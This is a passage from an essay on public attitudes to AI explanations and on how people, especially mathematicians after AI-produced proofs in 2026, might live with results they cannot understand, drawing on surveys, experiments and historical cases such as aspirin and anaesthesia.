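Most people want an explanation when it doesn't make the AI less accurate. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of AI that reasons as people do, reports a survey about AIs that were all equally accurate. In it, 86.6% of participants could imagine preferring an AI with human-like reasoning to one that hid its process or reasoned like a machine. This is weak evidence of a general preference, since participants only had to imagine one such case. But when the survey asked about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, people's first choice was an AI that reasoned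 like a person, was easy to understand, and could be modified.

People disagree more when they have to give up accuracy to get an explanation. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer offered 468 people a choice of three imaginary systems. One was 75% accurate and fully transparent, one 85% accurate and partly transparent, and one 95% accurate and not transparent. The average and spread of the choices imply that about a third of the participants chose each system.

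Participants cared more about accuracy in medicine. Their odds of choosing a more accurate system were nearly twice as high for diagnosing an eye disease as for hiring or credit scoring. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) also reports that accuracy mattered more to people than anything else about a medical AI, although they liked having a clinician present. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each discussed the question for five days. They favoured accuracy in health care but elsewhere valued explanations at least as much, partly because people can learn from an explanation and improve their prospects. A patient may have less use for an account of how a program read a scan than a rejected job applicant has for the reason they were turned down.

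*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest set of studies, seven with 2,475 people in total. In one, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for an accurate AI to be explainable. The median was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photographs. In another, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high.

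So people cared most about explanations in the same cases where they were most willing to sacrifice them for accuracy. This is understandable, because accuracy also matters more when the stakes are high. It is more surprising that people favoured accuracy by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, since an AI that is not at all accurate is useless. Some participants may have used the slider just to show that they cared about both.

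### Choosing not to know

People's stated views on explanations can differ from what they do when offered one. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a real $10,000 loan and had to choose between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classified as high risk. About 80% asked to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% asked for the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

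Some participants seem to have avoided explanations to protect themselves. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid avoided explanations more often than the others, especially if they knew the explanation might involve race or gender. When Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, this difference almost disappeared.

A second experiment found a more innocent reason for not wanting an explanation. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, perhaps because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. Then they learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they could now ignore the label if the gap was the reason for it. But the amount they would pay fell by about a quarter, and it rose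 only when Chan explained this logic to them.

The doctors who read the asthma rule combined an explanation with their own knowledge in this way. Chan's participants didn't realize they could do this, so people may lose a lot when explanations disappear and hardly notice.

### Judges are black boxes too

In 2013 Eric Loomis, an American, pleaded guilty to driving a car without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence, partly because an algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that the algorithm was a trade secret, so nobody could tell him how it had produced his rating. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) points out that judges don't usually explain how they assess a defendant either, and that this seems to worry people less. The paper suggests this is because people believe they understand how a judge decides.

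To test this, they used a method that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how things like zippers and can openers work. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because they discovered how little they could explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was bigger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works.

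Bonezzi and colleagues ran three experiments with about 400 people each. Half the participants rated their understanding of a decision-maker straight away, and the other half had to explain how it reached its decisions first. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.96 | 3.03 |
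| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People felt they understood the human decision-maker much better until they tried to explain what that person did. Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that the decision-maker does the same. In a further experiment, some participants described how they differed from a radiologist before rating their understanding. Their ratings fell by only 0.36 points after explaining, compared with 1.06 points for the other participants.

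In experiments with 2,699 people, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*) found the same illusion about doctors and concluded that it partly explains why people resist medical AI.

This weakens the complaint that AI is uniquely mysterious, but the complaint still has some basis. People can roughly guess what a judge thinks by imagining themselves in the judge's place, and that probably works better than imagining themselves as an algorithm. A judge can also answer questions, though perhaps not always truthfully.

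### Empty explanations

If people want explanations mainly for the feeling they give, an empty explanation might satisfy them. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this on 189 Americans. The participants practised choosing the age at which imaginary people should claim Social Security, the American state pension, to get the most money over their lives. After each case, the program showed them the best age. One group got no explanation. Another got a real one, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get bigger monthly payments. The third got an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run.

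In a test without any help, people who had seen real explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 2.9 years for those who had seen no explanations and 3.1 years for those who had seen empty ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. People were as satisfied with the AI that gave empty explanations as with the one that gave real ones.

People who got empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who got none, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer an empty explanation to no explanation. Some earlier experiments suggest they do. In a 2019 study that Shymanski and colleagues summarise, people put more trust in a program that recommended healthy choices when it gave reasons, and empty reasons raised trust as much as real ones.

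In a classic 1978 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had people ask to go first at a photocopier. When they had five pages to copy, 60% of those in line agreed when given no reason, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies". With 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference. People seem to check a reason more carefully when more depends on it, which is reassuring about the tramline but less reassuring about the hundreds of small questions people ask an AI.

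### Explanations that persuade

Language models usually give detailed explanations, which can be convincing whether or not the answer is right. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people felt they understood an AI's decisions better, and trusted it more, when the charts came with an explanation written by a language model. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared ways of learning from AI among 85 participants. Those who used a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but had learned the least, while those who got hints learned the most.

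Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people hard exam questions in science and mathematics with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for judging correctly whether the AI was right. There were 25 people in each group:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
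|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The AI's reasoning as it worked | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures show that seeing the AI's reasoning made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. This is milder than their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People were best at spotting wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be luck.

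A smaller finding is more worrying. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them see how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards. The figure for the AI's own reasoning was 56.5%.

The effect of an explanation depends partly on how much people already know. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors diagnose skin conditions with an AI's help. When a language model explained the AI's suggestion, lay people tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong, while the doctors were harder to mislead. Digital Health Insights adds that the explanations gave the doctors a better sense of when to be confident, though they didn't necessarily make them more accurate. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm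 than good*, reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that even experts can make worse decisions when AI advice comes with reasons than when it doesn't.

If nobody could follow a machine's real reasons, everyone would be in the position of Xu's lay participants. A simplified explanation might then be worse than none, because it would make people more confident without helping them spot mistakes.

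### Refusal and overtrust

People can also reject a machine they ought to use. In five experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's next forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They had seen it make mistakes, and they forgave a person's mistakes more easily. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

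Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019. In their experiments, people gave more weight to the same advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The participants usually hadn't seen the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the difference. They also didn't need reasons for the advice. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites other studies in which people trusted an algorithm's recommendations without any explanation of how it worked.

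Control seems to matter too. In later experiments by Dietvorst's team, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This fits with people wanting an AI they can modify and a clinician in the room. Some people who ask for an explanation may really want to be able to intervene.

If these findings carry over to a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow, people may trust it least on the questions where they have the best evidence that it is reliable. A wrong forecast of next month's traffic will be obvious, and the council might drop the machine even though its own staff do worse. Nobody will see its advice about the next century fail, so people will have less reason to become averse to it.

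### Scientists who think they understand

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists who use AI may overestimate how much they understand. According to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*, they read about 100 papers, books and other documents and identified three illusions. Scientists may mistake an AI's knowledge for their own. They may study mainly the questions that AI can handle and think they have covered everything. They may also think an AI has no point of view, when it has picked one up from its data and its makers.

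This warning is based on reading, not an experiment on scientists, but the first illusion fits the results with zippers and judges. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this illusion will grow as answers become easier to get, because people tend to feel that they know whatever they can look up.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) replies that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that scientists can expose their illusions by stating their predictions before they test them. This works well when the scientists make the predictions. If an AI makes them, a successful test shows that the AI was right, but the scientists may understand no more than Süel's team did. To check their own understanding, they would have to make some predictions without the AI, as the grandmasters did when they tried new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves.

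### Does the discomfort fade?

There is little evidence on whether people get used to answers without reasons. In the study by Hunsicker and colleagues, people who were familiar with similar systems were no more willing than others to give up transparency, but few participants were very familiar with them. Digital Health Insights mentions a survey in which heavier users of AI trusted it more. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more. Professional Go players now copy moves they can't explain as part of their daily training, so people can learn to work this way, though it is harder to say whether it still bothers them.

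*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions the usual assumption that people trust what they understand, and argues that they may also need trust because explaining is difficult. Even if this is true, needing to trust something doesn't make people comfortable with it.

The experiments are also weak evidence about how people react to truths that nobody can ever explain. A typical participant spent a few minutes on a question that somebody else could have explained, such as when to claim a pension. Someone who knows that no explanation will ever come might react differently. If Gopnik is right, that person might still feel driven to look for one. If the discomfort is mostly a need for closure, being told firmly that nobody will ever know might end it.

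## Can people learn to live with truths they cannot explain?

In 1713 Isaac Newton added a few pages to his *Principia* admitting that he didn't know what caused gravity and declining to guess. He wrote that it was enough that gravity existed and followed the laws he had given. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz complained that this turned gravity into a perpetual miracle, but within two or three generations most physicists had stopped worrying about the cause.

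People could accept Newton's law of gravity without knowing what caused gravity because they could follow everything else. Under the law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the earth as an apple is, so in one second it should fall 1/3,600 as far (60 × 60 = 3,600). An apple falls 4.9 metres in its first second. That gives about 1.4 millimetres for the moon, which matches how far its path bends towards the earth each second. Anyone who can do this calculation can do a similar one for Jupiter's moons, but someone who has only a machine's conclusion may have no calculation to do.

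### Aspirin, ether and quantum mechanics

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and fever. No one could have found this in 1899, because no one had yet discovered prostaglandins. Vane's work also explained why aspirin upsets the stomach, since some prostaglandins protect the stomach's lining.

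In the meantime, anyone with a headache could tell that aspirin worked, but not whether it caused rare harms. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for most of a century before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and kill.

General anaesthesia is a better precedent because the explanation is still incomplete. Surgeons have used it since 1846, when the dentist William Morton publicly gave a patient ether in Boston. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton noticed that substances that dissolve more easily in olive oil are stronger anaesthetics. Researchers now think these drugs act mainly on proteins in nerve cells, but they don't agree on how this removes consciousness. Anaesthesia has still become far safer, largely because anaesthetists monitor the patient's breathing, pulse and oxygen throughout and can change the dose at once.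 But without a full theory, they have no direct way to measure consciousness, and a British and Irish audit in 2014 found about one report of accidental awareness for every 19,000 general anaesthetics.

Horgan recalls that physics teachers tell students who worry about what quantum mechanics means to "shut up and calculate". Students who take this advice can still work out how an unfamiliar atom will behave. But if everyone had taken it, physics could have missed a discovery. John Bell, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, kept asking what the theory meant. In 1964 he proved that it predicts links between distant particles that no theory of a certain common-sense kind can match. Experiments confirmed the links, and some methods of encryption now rely on them.

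These unexplained things also arrived slowly. Pharmacologists had 72 years to think about aspirin, whereas OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on a single day in October 2026.

### A wheel and a poisonous root

People can even improve something without understanding it. In an experiment published in 2019 by Maxime Derex and three colleagues, participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track by sliding a weight in or out on each of its four spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

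Weights near the centre make the wheel faster because it is easier to turn, and an uneven arrangement can speed it up by giving it a push at the start. The wheels got faster from one person to the next in a chain. But participants at the end of a chain were no better than those at the beginning at predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

In another version, participants could also write a theory for the next person, but this didn't make the wheels improve faster. Most theories covered only one of the two effects, and people who inherited such a theory explored less and learned less about the other effect.

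Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, gives a more serious example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava, a root that many people in the Amazon live on, contains substances that release cyanide. The Tukanoans of Colombia scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for two more days before baking it. A cook who doubted the need for all these steps might just boil the roots, which would save hours of work, remove the bitter taste and prevent most immediate sickness. The remaining cyanide would harm her family over years, and she would probably never connect their illness with the missing steps. The Portuguese took cassava to Africa without the Amazonian procedure, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

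So it can be wise to follow a procedure that nobody can explain, and dangerous to drop steps that seem pointless. Generations of cooks had tried the cassava procedure on themselves, but a machine's new procedure would have no such history. Derex's participants saw a speed after every attempt, but when harm takes years to appear, people may make a procedure worse while every test they think of seems to show an improvement.

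### AlphaFold

Biologists already rely on an AI whose predictions they can't fully explain. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them, and by 2022 the company had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists have no full theory of how a chain finds its shape, and they can't read one in AlphaFold's network.

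Biologists have good reasons to use AlphaFold anyway. The organisers of a regular competition tested it on protein shapes that experimenters had measured but not yet published, so it couldn't have memorised them. It also gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so biologists know where to be careful. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues later compared predictions with measurements and found that even some high-confidence parts were wrong. They recommended treating the predictions as valuable hypotheses. A biologist who doubts a prediction can still measure the protein.

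AlphaFold is therefore more like aspirin than like a truth beyond the cognitive horizon. People can't follow how it gets its answers, but they understand what a protein's shape is and can independently check whether a prediction is right.

### Using a claim without believing it

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. To believe a claim, in his sense, is to be disposed to feel that it is true, which people can't do at will. They can, however, choose to accept a claim by adopting a policy of using it as a premise. For the length of a trial, a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent whether or not she believes it.

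This helps most when a truth feels wrong. Someone who still feels that the two unopened doors in the Monty Hall puzzle are equally good can switch doors anyway.

Bas van Fraassen made a similar distinction central to his view of science in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He thinks a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe it is right about what people can observe. She can use the theory of electrons to design a radio and leave open whether electrons exist. Similarly, a biologist could rely on AlphaFold to predict what her experiments will show without believing it represents how proteins fold.

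Acceptance without belief is less useful in mathematics. People who have seen the checks on the Riemann proof have every reason to believe the theorem, but they lack an explanation. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that mathematicians may come to use "verified but partially opaque results" as tools. This is probably right, but it is strange to call a theorem a tool if hardly anyone needs to use it.

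Accepting a claim without an explanation is also risky, because people may build other claims on it and forget that those depend on it. Mathematicians have used the Riemann hypothesis without a proof for more than a century, but they avoided this problem by beginning each theorem that assumes it with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". People who rely on a machine's unexplained results could label the conclusions that depend on them in the same way, so that they would know what to re-examine if a result turned out to be wrong.

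### Keats and Anselm

In a letter of December 1817, the poet John Keats praised what he called negative capability, the ability to remain in uncertainty and doubt "without any irritable reaching after fact & reason". He thought Shakespeare had it, and that Coleridge lacked it because Coleridge couldn't be content with half-knowledge.

The best argument for negative capability is that people who can't bear a missing reason tend to accept a bad one. Derex's participants would have explored more without their neighbours' half-right theories. Language models can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, so the ability to say "nobody knows why" and leave it at that for a while may become more useful.

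But Keats was describing how to write poetry. If Vane had been content with half-knowledge, doctors might still not know why aspirin upsets the stomach. Negative capability seems most useful while people wait for an explanation, and it doesn't help them decide whether a machine's claim is true.

Anselm, an eleventh-century monk who became archbishop of Canterbury, kept looking for reasons for what he already believed. He originally called his *Proslogion* "Faith Seeking Understanding", and wrote in it that he believed in order to understand. In a later dialogue, his pupil Boso says it would be negligent to be firm in the faith and make no effort to understand it.

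Something like this worked for the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero. They could hardly have found the point of its odd moves if they had dismissed them as mistakes. Alpöge took a similar attitude to the Riemann hypothesis. He announced the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and promised to do his best "to understand and impart understanding" of the argument. Since the theorem is certainly true, people who look for the reason won't waste years trying to explain something false.

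Anselm believed first and then tried to understand, but he believed in a God who could not deceive him. People who trust a machine in the same way may invent convincing reasons for a false claim, which will make it harder to give up. For someone who doesn't share Anselm's faith, his approach makes sense only after a check that doesn't rely on the machine's own output.

### Refusing to count it

Some people would rather not call such results knowledge, or even proofs. A year before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be a proof. "I just don't care that that exists," he said. Cutts (2026) quotes him in *AI is turning math into a science* and calculates that a person would need more than 13 working years just to read the 17 million lines. She replies that Lean's users can verify a proof without reading it.

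Peter Scholze, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, has said that he will not use AI at all and will "die on that hill", Kevin Buzzard reports in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) on his blog Xena. Buzzard illustrates Scholze's concern with elliptic curves, equations that number theorists grade by rank, a measure of how many independent solutions they have. The human mathematicians who found a curve of rank 29 explained it geometrically. Scholze said that "we didn't *learn* anything really" from the newer curves of ranks 30 and 31, which came as equations without an explanation.

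The most ambitious case for refusal comes from Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. He argues that mathematics showed the Enlightenment that people could know things without relying on authority, because any patient reader could follow Euclid to the end. He doesn't object to using machines as long as people still understand the mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, for example, worked on fluid equations with Alpöge and a machine's help, and could still explain the main ideas to Tao in half an hour on the telephone. Gamburd expects machines to soon produce proofs that people don't understand, because the companies reward them for proofs that a checker accepts, but not for making proofs readable.

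Mathematicians have a practical reason to refuse to count unreadable proofs as knowledge. If they give these proofs full credit, companies have less reason to produce readable ones. But people must still decide whether to act on a result they refuse to call knowledge. If surgeons had refused to use ether until someone explained consciousness, they would still be operating on patients in pain. Given an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could instead record the hypothesis as true and list why it is true as an open problem.

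### Becoming interpreters

Ted Chiang (2000) imagined another role for people in "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a one-page story in *Nature*. He wrote it as an editorial in a scientific journal that hasn't received a report of original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people with genetically altered brains, now do all the research and share it directly from brain to brain. Ordinary scientists interpret that research instead. Some decipher clumsy translations of metahuman papers, some take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work, and some observe metahuman laboratories from a distance.

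Chiang's editor considers the objection that interpreting the metahumans' work is a waste of time, as if Native Americans had tried to learn to smelt bronze when they could already get steel tools from Europeans. He answers that people are not competing with the metahumans and are in no danger from them. People may also notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a treatment that would gradually raise an adult's mind to the metahuman level. This is a good answer, but it depends on the more capable minds leaving everyone else in peace. The story's interpreters also aren't very successful, and even the most brilliant of them find the translations puzzling.

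Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose a similar role for real mathematicians and are much more cheerful about it. They want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which people compete to prove a theorem first and then keep the credit. It should value knowledge, judgment and the ability to explain instead. As McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, recounts, they compare mathematicians to a city that uses gold as money and receives visitors who can make gold from anything. (McBurnett adds that Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, and that Etingof dates his views to before then.)

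In a shorter version of the essay, Etingof and Gerovitch describe how a research group might work. Students and a faculty member discuss a problem and take notes. The faculty member gives the notes to an AI, and the students divide its response among themselves to study and check. The group then writes down what it has understood and revises it. Etingof and Gerovitch would judge the group partly by how much its members had learned.

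They also argue that people will remain contributors, because any library of results is finite while mathematics is infinite. This is true but not very comforting, because work can be new without being worth doing, like most of the infinitely many sums that nobody has ever done. Whether people can still contribute depends on whether they can find anything worthwhile before a machine does.

Other mathematicians dislike the idea of becoming interpreters. In *Mathematics and the LLM*, Gualtieri (2026) objects to reducing the discipline to explaining machines' "digital exhaust". Interpreters may also fall behind. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) raises the question of what happens when AI builds on AI results that people haven't digested. This may already be happening. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended Alpöge's method to whole families of related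 problems within ten days, though the result is so far conditional on three published theorems.

AI can interpret too. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, thinks that people who understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers could do many new things with them, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. If they are, the remaining reason to interpret is that people want to understand for themselves. This reason, which Etingof and Gerovitch rely on when they describe mathematics as part of human culture, doesn't depend on people being better than machines at anything.

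### What mathematicians felt in autumn 2026

After OpenAI's October release, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said, "Tuesday night, I cried and it woke up my daughter." Thompson (2026) quotes him in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*. Thompson also interviewed Strogatz, who had predicted the end of insight twenty years earlier. Strogatz had cried too, though on some days he was exhilarated. He felt that Archimedes, who wrote to a colleague that later discoverers would add to his theorems, had been writing to people like him. Thompson comments that OpenAI is interrupting this long conversation between generations by publishing hundreds of proofs.

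In *Care for a little more AI?* (August 2026), Duminil-Copin asked whether mathematics needed a rapid increase in AI proofs, though he accepted that they would help with urgent practical problems. In October, OpenAI announced solutions to 16 problems he cared about, in more than 3,500 pages. The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan reports how he explained what he had lost. As a young man, he repeatedly failed to prove a conjecture about percolation, the study of how fluids pass through porous material. While working on a simpler version, he met Vincent Tassion, who became an important collaborator, and some of his failed ideas later solved other problems. He compares open problems to lighthouses that people walk towards at night, learning the way and meeting others as they go.

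For Yates, the news about the Riemann hypothesis was like waking up to find that a mountain outside the bedroom window had disappeared. Alpöge himself described the loss of "a principal guiding light". But he also wrote that he was so amazed by what he had seen that he believed it was the start of something far greater across science.

Others felt pleasure. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. "I am stunned," he wrote. Buzzard says he wakes up every morning excited about the future of the field, although he knows a doctoral student who wondered what the point of it all was after ChatGPT immediately solved a step the student had been stuck on. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Jean-Pierre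 Serre, who spoke on his 100th birthday in September of the pleasure of "watching mathematics move forward".

These people chose to speak in public during a few startling weeks, so they may not be typical. But their accounts suggest that much of the grief has little to do with missing explanations. Even if OpenAI's 3,500 pages had been a pleasure to read, Duminil-Copin would still have lost his lighthouses. A clear explanation would show him why a theorem is true, but it would not give him the years of searching or the people he met on the way.

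András Juhász of Oxford argues in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), also on Proofs and Prompts, that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, rather than preserve unsolved problems that protect a familiar way of working. But people like Duminil-Copin acquired that ability by working on unsolved problems. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest that students could still train on problems whose answers are known, as music students practise pieces that others have played better. It isn't yet clear that this would produce the same persistence as working on unsolved problems.

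Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks mathematicians should ask what they want to happen to mathematics, rather than ask what will happen to it as if they were spectators. Critics accuse them of moving the goalposts by now saying that understanding always mattered more than theorems. Braverman answers that setting the goalposts is their job, and that nobody would blame an appraiser for lowering the price of gold on the day someone discovered how to make it. Buzzard adds that the results that won major prizes had long brought new understanding as well as a hard theorem, so the standard isn't entirely new.

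### When is it reasonable to live without a reason?

An anaesthetist doesn't know exactly how her drugs remove consciousness. She can still use them with confidence because she watches the patient for signs of trouble, which would appear fairly soon, and she can turn down the gas. The cook who only boils her cassava can check that the bitterness has gone, but the cassava may still poison people slowly. Before people rely on an unexplained answer, they therefore need to ask what could go wrong slowly or rarely, and whether anyone is measuring it.

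The councillors with their unexplained forecast of full trams could run frequent buses along the route for a year before laying any track. Empty buses would be a warning, though buses are an imperfect test of demand for trams. The councillors could also let residents challenge the forecast. A resident who knows that the factory at the end of the line is about to close could ask whether the forecast accounted for this, even if she can't follow the AI's reasoning, and the council could run it again with the closure included. Her question would only help if someone had the power to delay or change the project.

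The philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad warned in 2025 against leaving AI to draw "oracular conclusions", because people would be "relinquishing agency over our practical decisions", as Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The Mathematician’s Essay* reports. Braverman also worries about a world in which everyone defers blindly to machines. He wants mathematically trained people spread through government, industry and daily life, so that someone can always question a result. They couldn't follow everything, but they could notice that a forecast was for something other than what the council had asked about.

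It is harder to say how long people should keep looking for a reason. Some facts have none, and people usually can't tell in advance which ones. Vane and Bell both found something useful after most people had stopped asking. That is an argument for letting a few people continue even when the search looks hopeless, though a weak one by itself, since hardly anyone remembers the searches that failed. But continuing costs little compared with the machines. Braverman estimates that the whole academic research community in American mathematics is roughly 8,000 people. According to Buzzard, an advisory group of senior mathematicians has asked the AI companies to help pay for understanding what they release.

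People who can no longer understand an answer can still notice when it stops working, as long as they remember what it was for. Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematicians to a fire brigade, which a town pays for even in years without a fire. This kind of expertise, they point out, takes years to build and survives only with constant practice, so a town that let its firefighters go could not train new ones in time for the next fire.
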